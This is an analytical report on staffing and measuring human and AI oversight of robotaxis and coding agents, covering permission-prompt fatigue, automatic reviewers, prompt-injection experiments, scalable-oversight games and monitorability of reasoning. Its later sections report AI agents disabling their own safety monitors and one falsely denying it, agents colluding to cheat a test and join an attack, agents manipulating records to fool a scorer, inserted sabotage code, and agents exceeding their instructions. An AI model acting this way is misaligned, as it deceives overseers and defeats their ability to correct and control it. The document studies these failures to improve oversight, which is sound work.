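Suppose a company reviews a random sample of trips and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the sample could have missed them. If each trip fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trips include no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

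n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a company has to review about 30,000 random trips and find no failures to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 trip in 10,000 fails. If it finds exactly one failure, it has to review about 47,000 trips in total to support the same claim. If reviewers notice only 80 percent of the failures they see, the company has to review 37,500 trips even if it finds no failures.

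One person watching 30,000 trips of 15 minutes each at eight times normal speed would need about 23 weeks, which a large company could easily afford. But Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly, so even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean over 100 failures a month.

A random audit would also probably have missed the freeway problem. If Waymo's cars made 2.5 million trips between April 11 and May 18, a random sample of 30,000 would have had about a one in seven chance of including any of the 13 incursions. Random audits measure common errors well, but to find rare ones, reviewers need to check the cases where those errors can happen, such as every trip that passes near a listed road closure.

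The same rule works for a particular kind of scene. If reviewers check 3,000 random encounters with stopped school buses and find no violation, they can be 95 percent confident that the cars commit a violation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such encounters. But they shouldn't rely on the cars to list the encounters, because a car that mistook a school bus for a truck would leave that encounter out. The school district's record of where its buses stopped would be a better starting point.

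A clean audit also applies only to the software running at the time. The school bus fault became a problem after a single release, so an audit from the month before would have been falsely reassuring.

### Why a falling request rate is ambiguous

Waymo says its cars now send fewer requests for help per mile. The cars may be getting into difficulty less often, or they may be detecting it less reliably when they do.

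Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 difficult scenes a month and can't handle 400 of them correctly without help. The cars recognize that they need help in 380 of those 400 scenes (95 percent) and request it, which leaves 20 unreported errors. By the next year, the number of requests has halved.

| | Scenes the cars can't handle | Share they recognize | Requests | Unrecognized errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
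| First year | 400 | 95 percent | 380 | 20 |
| Next year, if the driving improved | 200 | 95 percent | 190 | 10 |
| Next year, if recognition got worse | 400 | 47.5 percent | 190 | 210 |

The supervisors have the same amount of work in both versions of the second year, but one fleet makes 21 times as many unrecognized errors as the other. A company that rewarded its engineers for reducing requests could get either result.

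Waymo's low rate of injury crashes makes it unlikely that its whole fleet has moved toward the bottom row. But the fleet could still move that way in one kind of scene without changing the crash rate much, as may have happened with school buses in September 2025.

To tell the two apart, a company needs a count of errors that doesn't rely on the car to detect them. School bus cameras provide one, and police notices provide another, though only for violations that an officer sees. Under California's rules, a company has 72 hours to pass a notice on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. If requests and these outside counts both fall, for the same amount of driving in the same kinds of places, the cars are probably improving. If only the requests fall, the cars are probably missing more of their own mistakes.

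A company could also send its assistants a random sample of scenes in which the car was confident, without making the car wait for the answer. At 36 seconds each, 1,000 scenes a week would take 10 hours. Whenever an assistant's answer differed from the car's, a second person could check which was right. This would measure unrecognized errors directly, as long as the mistakes were visible in the recordings.

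Two independent ways of finding errors can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose bus cameras find 20 illegal passings and the company's own monitoring finds 15, including 12 of those the cameras found. The company found 60 percent of the cameras' 20, so its 15 are probably about 60 percent of the total, which would be 25. The true total would probably be somewhat higher, because a passing that is hard to spot with one method is often hard to spot with the other. NHTSA requested the information needed for this calculation when it asked Waymo how the company had learned of each passing.

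## What usage data and experiments show about people supervising AI agents

Most of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from programming. In February 2026 Anthropic published the rate at which people step in, the kind of figure that the robotaxi companies withheld from Senator Markey. In experiments since then, researchers have planted dangerous requests and counted how many people approved them.

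### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from two sources. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it could see only single actions, such as running a program or sending a message, on its public interface for developers, where other companies run their own agents on Claude models. Claude labeled the data, for example by how complex each task was, and the researchers could not check those labels against the original conversations because of privacy rules.

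The study measured turns, each of which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat, and Anthropic thinks an influx of new users may be part of the reason. By August Anthropic was promoting models that people could leave running for hours, so the February figures probably understate how long agents run now.

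Turn length is the closest match to a robot's neglect time. A slower model likewise appears more independent because it takes longer to do the same work.

### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | About 20 percent | Over 40 percent |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5 percent | About 9 percent |

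People who interrupt an agent more also let it act without permission more often, so their interruptions don't necessarily show less trust. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens and rarely have to stop one halfway, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

The shift to automatic approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions only if users with automatic approval interrupted far more often than everyone else. If they interrupted 21 percent of turns and everyone else interrupted 1 percent, moving from 20 to 40 percent automatic approval would raise the overall rate from 5 to 9 percent. If the gap between the two groups is any smaller, something else must have contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. These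 users may also have differed from others from the start. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

Interruptions of AI agents resemble disengagements in driverless cars, and their rate is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, which the company presents as progress. It presents the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. Both readings may be right, but if so, the rate means little without a second measure. For its staff, Anthropic also measured Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks, which doubled over the same months.

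The reasons for interrupting also vary. In 32 percent of cases, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14 percent, the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step personally. Those interruptions need not indicate a fault, just as a test driver may switch off the automation to stop for lunch. Anthropic did not report how many interruptions prevented damage, or how many damaging actions users failed to interrupt.

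On the developer interface, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex, which had the most steps to check. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none.

### How often agents ask for help

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, much as a driverless car requests help. On complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, accounting for 35 percent of stops, is to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11 percent are to get approval before acting.

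These requests almost by definition block the agent's work. An agent that has asked which of two designs to build stays idle until somebody chooses, whereas Waymo's cars usually keep working on the problem while they wait for an answer.

Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that it may stop at the wrong moments. To find out, the company would need to know how often Claude should have asked and didn't, which the usage data doesn't record. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described such cases, in which agents did more than they were asked to do but stayed inside the workspace they were allowed to use. The agents broke no permission rule, so no prompt appeared, much as a driverless car can drive past a school bus without requesting help.

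### What people do with permission prompts

Permission prompts differ from other requests because a rule triggers them whether or not the agent is unsure. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reported 97 percent.

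People who approve nearly every command may still be reviewing carefully. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent of them. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve every request automatically. But a user may reject a safe plan as a matter of taste.

The ways people avoid permission prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only three read the prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, which is a second reason to doubt that automatic approval measures confidence.

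*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do (a few reports involved both). The sample contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how risky automatic approval is.

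### A planted dangerous command

To measure directly how often people answer permission prompts wrongly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were joining an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

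Testers also became less attentive during a session, catching about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In a session with 200 prompts, three-quarters of the prompts come after the 50th.

The study had limits. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a real database. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change. But the commands were meant to be easy to recognize, and engineers would have to be far more careful than the testers to bring 13.6 percent to an acceptable level.

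The product change was auto mode, in which software instead of the user reviews each risky action. It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August. A quick filter that errs toward blocking checks the action first, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and let through six that they had stopped.

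By those numbers, a tired human would also add little as a second check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands it blocked. The commands that were hard for the software were apparently hard for people too, so a company can't assume that two layers of review will fail independently.

Auto mode does worse on subtler cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and that version missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's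 history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, also has an automatic reviewer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Codex and Claude Code against malicious instructions hidden in material the agents read. The attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time against Codex with full access and 5.8 percent of the time with its reviewer on. None succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

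Auto mode hands a session back to the user for manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, so people see far fewer requests than before. As with robotaxis, the drop in requests does not by itself measure how many dangerous actions got through.

### How long a good answer takes

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both wrong answers and handling time in an experiment on requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Misled by instructions hidden in a vendor's note, the agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

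Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55 percent | 92 percent | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43 percent | 90 percent | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 33 percent | 88 percent | 39 seconds |
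| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24 percent | 86 percent | 33 seconds |

The last screen cut unsafe approvals by more than half compared with the shortest prompt, but doubled the review time. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same information may have helped further, but the plausible effect ranges from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Reviewers with the fullest screens also refused slightly more safe requests, and each of those refusals would delay an agent unnecessarily.

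Even with the worst screen, which gave almost no information, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45 percent of unsafe requests. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. The volunteers' only job was to review, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, while the testers were busy with other work and met one dangerous command among many routine ones. The prevalence effect predicts this difference, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure it is the cause. If it is, Hossain and colleagues' error rates are too optimistic for real use, where unsafe requests are rare.

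These times are close to the 19 to 48 seconds that Cruise's figures imply for an average remote assistance session. But the scenarios had at most 12 steps, and reviewing several hundred lines of code would take much longer. None of the usage studies reports how long people look at a prompt before they answer it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but much of that time may go to writing instructions or waiting. So only small experiments have measured handling time, one of the two numbers a planner needs to calculate offered load.

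### One person with several agents

Programmers now often run more than one agent at once. For *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers interviewed 14 developers who do this regularly. The developers most commonly ran three sessions at once, and the most anyone had handled interactively was eight.

The developers kept their agents in separate windows and watched for small cues, such as a spinner that had stopped. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that needed an immediate answer. One developer said of finding a session in this state, "it's stuck there". Drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had the same problem. Robotaxi companies largely avoid this problem by using a shared queue, but most programmers have no equivalent.

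The researchers then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, records each session and shows all the agents on one dashboard, with a blinking card for any agent that needs an answer. Sixteen developers at the company each worked on two projects for 20 minutes, one with the tool and one without.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.3 | 3.3 |
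| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Output per minute rose by 63 percent, but the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting their agents. They also didn't have to review or merge the code. The increase works out to 3.7 minutes per task without the tool and 2.2 minutes with it. If every task had also needed 10 minutes of careful review, the totals would have been 13.7 and 12.2 minutes, and output per minute would have risen by only about 12 percent.

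Many programmers appear to skip reviewing agents' code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94 percent missed sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. When a monitor displayed warnings, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code. They also cite measurements that agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about 5. Three agents writing continuously would produce text 19 to 26 times as fast as one person can read it.

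Counts of approvals and interruptions also omit the supervision that happens before an agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, found that oversight begins with configuration and planning. Most of the people Long and colleagues interviewed divided the work so that agents would not edit the same files, and some wrote down success criteria in advance. A remote assistant can't prepare this way, because the trip is already under way when the request arrives. An hour spent writing a clear specification might prevent more errors than an hour spent answering prompts, but these studies did not compare the two.

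### When the overseer is the weaker party

In the planted-command experiment, people failed at something they could have done with more attention. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a different problem, in which the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. They used AI models on both sides so they could vary the gap in capability. The overseer is called the Guard, and the model trying to get past it is called Houdini.

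The researchers had many pairs of models play four games and recorded how often each Guard won. From the results they gave every model two ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, one for its play as Guard (G) and one for its play as Houdini (H). The Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24 percent of the time when it is 200 points behind and 9 percent when it is 400 points behind.

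The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once more ability no longer helps. How steeply skill rose with ability differed between games. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In the coding game, ability helped Houdini more than the Guard, though mainly because stronger models were better at writing sabotage that worked, not at hiding it.

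The researchers then estimated how well oversight would work if the strongest system scored 400 points higher in general ability than the first trusted overseer. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7 percent |
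| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5 percent |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping its developer | 9.4 percent |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

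These estimates already assume the best possible use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the gap in general ability is 400 points, each point adds one point of skill at the game, and Guard and Houdini are equally skilled when their general ability is equal. A single check then succeeds 9 percent of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point checks, each succeeds 24 percent of the time, but both succeed only 6 percent of the time. If the game instead gives the Guard a 400-point head start, the success rate is 50 percent with one check, 58 percent with two, and 52 percent with four. Extra layers therefore help only when the task favors the overseer, and even then too many lower the success rate.

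The percentages don't predict how human supervisors would perform. The models date from 2025 or earlier, the games are simple, and each Houdini misbehaved only because it was instructed to. The study adds a way to express wrong answers as a function of the gap in ability. The driving records contain no comparable measure, because a remote assistant can recognize a school bus at least as well as the car can.

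### Reading an agent's reasoning

One way to narrow that gap is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Companies commonly have a second AI model watch an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

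Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without visible working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use.

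A company that reviews an agent's work afterward can still see every action in the log, but the written reasoning may no longer show why the agent took it. This corresponds to missed failures in the car records.

Auto mode is less exposed to this problem because Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the software that approves actions, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. But a monitor that checks only actions can miss a violation when each step looks harmless, as in the invoice scenario. Hossain and colleagues addressed this without using the agent's reasoning, through software that records which files an agent used to make each new one. In their tests, it detected 89 percent of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks that caused real harm to one agent's user fell from 43 percent to 5 percent.

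## Planning human supervision for thousands of AI agents

Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI agents that write and test software. Each agent asks a person two questions an hour, and each answer takes 90 seconds. These numbers are illustrative because no company appears to have published its own, but a company could measure them in a week. They are enough to do the same calculations for agents that a robotaxi company needs to do for its cars.

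### How many people the questions need

The agents send 20,000 questions an hour. At 90 seconds each, that is enough work to keep 500 people constantly busy. The square-root staffing rule gives about 545 people on duty. They would be busy 92 percent of the time, and if the average answer took nine seconds longer, they could no longer keep up. Limiting that to 70 percent would take 714 people on duty, or about 3,000 full-time jobs if the agents run day and night.

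| Questions per agent per hour | Time per answer | Offered load | Staff by the square-root rule | Staff at 70 percent utilization | Agents per person at 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 seconds | 500 | 545 | 714 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 90 seconds | 50 | 64 | 71 | 140 |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 5,000 | 5,141 | 7,143 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 15 minutes | 500 | 545 | 714 | 14 |

The company can choose how often its agents ask questions. Frequent questions let a person correct a misunderstanding before an agent spends an afternoon working from it, but they also take up staff time, wear down attention and leave agents idle. If each answer takes 90 seconds, an agent that asks twice an hour and waits for each reply loses at least three minutes an hour.

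A company can cut the questions to a tenth by limiting what agents can reach, so that most actions need no approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within such a restricted workspace, called a sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. Letting agents decide for themselves when to ask takes less work, but then the company depends on their noticing when they can't handle a task. The company has cut the wrong questions if audits and customers go on finding as many errors as before.

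The bottom half of the table is more worrying. A person could plausibly choose between two designs in 90 seconds. If they have to read the agent's work before answering, 15 minutes is more realistic, and the original rate of questions would then require over 5,000 people. Each agent would also spend half its time waiting. At that point the company might as well have its staff do much of the work themselves.

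Instead of having people read every change, an organization could have them read only the riskiest ones in full, or have agents submit smaller changes along with test results. Reading everything gives the best chance of catching a subtle fault, but only if people do it. Tests are much quicker to check, but an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

The company can tell from answer times whether reviewers are still reading. Adults usually read about 5 tokens a second, so a 4,500-token change takes about 15 minutes to read. Someone who approves it after 90 seconds has read at most a tenth of it. The company should watch for this early, because overloaded reviewers may not cause a visible failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before anything goes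 wrong.

### When a fifth of the agents ask at once

Suppose a shared fault, such as a broken login service, makes 2,000 agents ask for help at once. Answering them one by one takes 50 hours of human time on top of the normal work. The table shows how long the staff need to clear the backlog, assuming that waiting agents make no other requests, as in the model of the San Francisco blackout.

| Normal questions per agent per hour | Staff on duty | Time to clear the backlog |
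|---|---|---|
| 2 | 545 | 33 minutes |
| 2 | 714 | 10 minutes |
| 0.2 | 64 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.2 | 71 | Nearly 2 hours |

The company that cut its questions to a tenth recovers most slowly from the surge, because it needs far fewer people on a normal day but the surge is as big as before.

Reserve staff would help, but if the 2,000 agents are really asking the same question, it is better to group the requests and have one person answer for all of them. Suppose people get 1 percent of such questions wrong. An average of 20 agents would act on a wrong answer either way, but a single answer carries a 1 percent chance that all 2,000 go wrong together. The company should therefore take much more care over that answer, and it has the time to do so. Three people could each spend an hour on it, using 3 hours of human time instead of the 50 needed to answer every request separately.

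The company also has to decide what an agent does if nobody answers. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses the Erlang C queueing formula to estimate the wait for an answer, then compares it with how long an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, the company has to add staff, send people fewer questions, or forbid that kind of action. If no one can answer in time, the framework treats the request as denied.

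Denial is a sensible default for deleting a database or emailing a customer, but a poor one for an agent trying to shut down a server that is leaking data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also says that a gate with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay would do more harm than acting. A company could list exceptions in advance, but the list should be short because each exception is also a way around the check.

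The age of the oldest unanswered request is the clearest warning of trouble. The average waiting time can stay low while a few requests sit unread or pass from team to team, because it usually includes only answered requests.

### Wrong answers

If one question in 1,000 asks a person to approve something harmful, there would be 480 harmful requests a day. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved 24 percent of unsafe requests even with the best screen, which would let 115 through. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands, which would let 415 through. These daily totals are only rough, because both experiments differ from real work and the share of harmful requests is a guess.

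The company could have people answer every request, or use a filter that sends them only the tenth it rates riskiest. If the filter forwards 90 percent of the harmful requests, 48 a day go ahead without anyone seeing them. The filter therefore makes the company less safe unless people become more attentive when they have fewer requests to judge.

| Harmful requests people approve when they see every question | Share they may approve with the filter before it makes things worse |
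|---|---|
| 24 percent | 16 percent |
| 50 percent | 44 percent |
| 86 percent | 85 percent |

If reviewers are tired, almost any improvement in their accuracy justifies the filter. Careful reviewers would have to make a third fewer mistakes to justify it, which is a lot to expect. There is some reason to expect improvement, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer commands as the number of prompts grew. The filter would also raise the share of harmful requests among those people see from 0.1 percent to nearly 1 percent, and people are less likely to miss things that are less rare.

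Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this choice on 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then its reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 percent. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57 percent when the reviewer was sent every action and 42 percent when it was sent 64 percent of them. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. A company could replace the assumption with its own data by planting test requests that should be refused but would do no harm if approved, and recording how often people approve them at different points in a shift. If approvals of these test requests rise toward the end, people are getting more requests than they can judge.

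Whether an answer is wrong is sometimes a matter of opinion. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, and the three agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less, but a company has to write down what counts as a wrong answer before it can measure an error rate.

### Auditing the work nobody asked about

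Agents also make mistakes without asking for help, so some people have to check finished work. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no serious failures, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 task in 1,000 fails seriously. At 15 minutes per task, this takes 750 hours, or a week's work for 19 people. That is a small addition to a staff of 714, but a company that has cut its live staff to 71 may find it expensive. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1 task in 10,000 fails would mean checking 30,000 tasks, a week's work for about 190 people.

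The company could focus its review on suspicious cases instead of choosing cases at random. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment in which targeted review caught about 15 percent more hidden misbehavior than spreading the same human effort across all cases. This was one comparison at one setting, so the gain may not hold elsewhere. Targeting also depends on knowing what a failure looks like. A random sample can reveal kinds of failure that nobody expected and, unlike targeted review, gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

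False alarms limit how far a company can rely on automatic flags. If each of the 10,000 agents takes 100 actions an hour, a monitor that flags 1 percent of harmless actions produces about 10,000 false alarms an hour. Reviewing them at 90 seconds each would occupy an average of 250 people, half as many as the agents' own questions did at the start.

It makes sense to do both, and to keep the random sample separate so that its error rate stays meaningful. If a customer or outside researcher reports a kind of failure the audit has never found, either the sample is too small or the auditors can't recognize that kind of failure.

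### Where agents differ from cars

Stopping is safer and less disruptive for most AI agents than for driverless cars. A car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance, while a coding agent that stops in its own workspace usually just finishes late. The lessons from cars are too pessimistic here, since a company can respond to a surge in requests for help by pausing thousands of agents without first finding a safe place for each to stop. Exceptions include an agent halfway through moving a customer database, or one that keeps a live service running.

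Agents can also do harm faster and at a greater distance than robotaxis. A robotaxi can hurt only people near it and needs time to get anywhere else, while an agent can change a shared program or send out a confidential file in one step. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to a system that watches agents for unwanted behavior, warns developers that an action may be complete before the system identifies a problem: "A stopped request does not undo earlier actions". If the lessons from driverless cars suggest that a supervisor who responds within seconds will be in time, they are too optimistic for agents. Making agents wait before any irreversible step removes much of the danger, but only for steps the company has recognized as irreversible.

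Supervisors may also be unable to judge an agent's work even with unlimited time, which is seldom a problem with questions from cars. Planning from experience with cars would be far too optimistic here, because adding staff would not solve the problem. The company can test for this by having an expert take an hour to review a sample of answers that supervisors gave in 90 seconds. If the expert often disagrees, and supervisors do no better with more time, they need different training or better evidence about the work.

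Robotaxis that share software can all misread the same road closure, but each one fails only when it reaches the closure. Agents can also spread a failure by communicating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, nearly all running the same model, had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Experience with driverless cars therefore understates how closely agents' failures can be linked. A staffing plan that assumes agents fail independently will underestimate how many supervisors are needed on the worst day, even if it is right about ordinary days. Isolating agents from one another helps, but isolation can fail, as it did with the OpenAI agents.

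Finally, a car may fail to detect that it needs help, but nothing in the driving record suggests that a car hid a failure from its supervisors. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two cases in October 2026 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the motive, planners can't assume that a supervisor can rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

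It is unclear how often this happens. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that the agents METR studied rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though many tried to manipulate the records of their own work to fool an automatic scorer. The lessons from driverless cars are therefore too optimistic where they rely on the supervised system's own reports, including any count of requests. A company needs logs that its agents cannot edit, and it should check that monitoring is still running. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off.

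Agents are easier to stop than robotaxis. This is the only one of these differences that favors the company with agents, and it is worth using fully. The company can keep an agent waiting a long time rather than approve its request hastily, which often isn't possible with a robotaxi in traffic.

### AI supervisors

The obvious alternative to hiring 714 people is to have another AI model answer most of the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this in their coding tools. In the OpenAI example, 720 of the 10,000 actions went beyond the sandbox and would otherwise have needed a person's approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

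If the 20,000 hourly questions shrank in the same proportion, people would receive about 83 an hour. At 90 seconds each, five people on duty would be enough. The remaining questions are probably the hard ones, so 15 minutes each may be a better estimate. At that rate, about 30 people would be needed.

AI reviewers also don't become less effective as a session goes on. Anthropic's blocked 89 percent of the planted commands, at the same rate throughout. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with its automatic reviewer. But people chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work. A model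 also did the grading, and both companies sell the tools they tested.

The main argument against AI supervisors is that they may share the agents' mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models with downloadable weights judge the same true and false claims. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

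p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies this to an agent that wrongly considers 10 percent of bad actions acceptable. The two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one of their methods, 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

| Reviewer | Bad actions the reviewer accepts | Correlation with the agent's errors | Share of the agent's mistakes the reviewer misses |
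|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10 percent | 0 | 10 percent |
| Same family | 10 percent | 0.36 | 42 percent |
| Different family | 10 percent | 0.26 | 33 percent |
| Same family but more accurate | 5 percent | 0.36 | 29 percent |

The reviewer in the second row looks 90 percent reliable on its own but misses 42 percent of the mistakes it is meant to catch. In this example, using a model from another company helps somewhat, but choosing a more accurate reviewer helps more. Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that mixing model families made little consistent difference to the number of shared errors. The models in their study judged simple statements, and the researchers suggest that errors may be more closely correlated when one model checks another's output, as a supervisor does.

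Adding more AI reviewers is less useful than it sounds, for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven families made the same mistakes when judging how two sentences relate. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2. The best single model did as well as the whole panel or better. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got only about two votes from 32 judges on a comparable measure.

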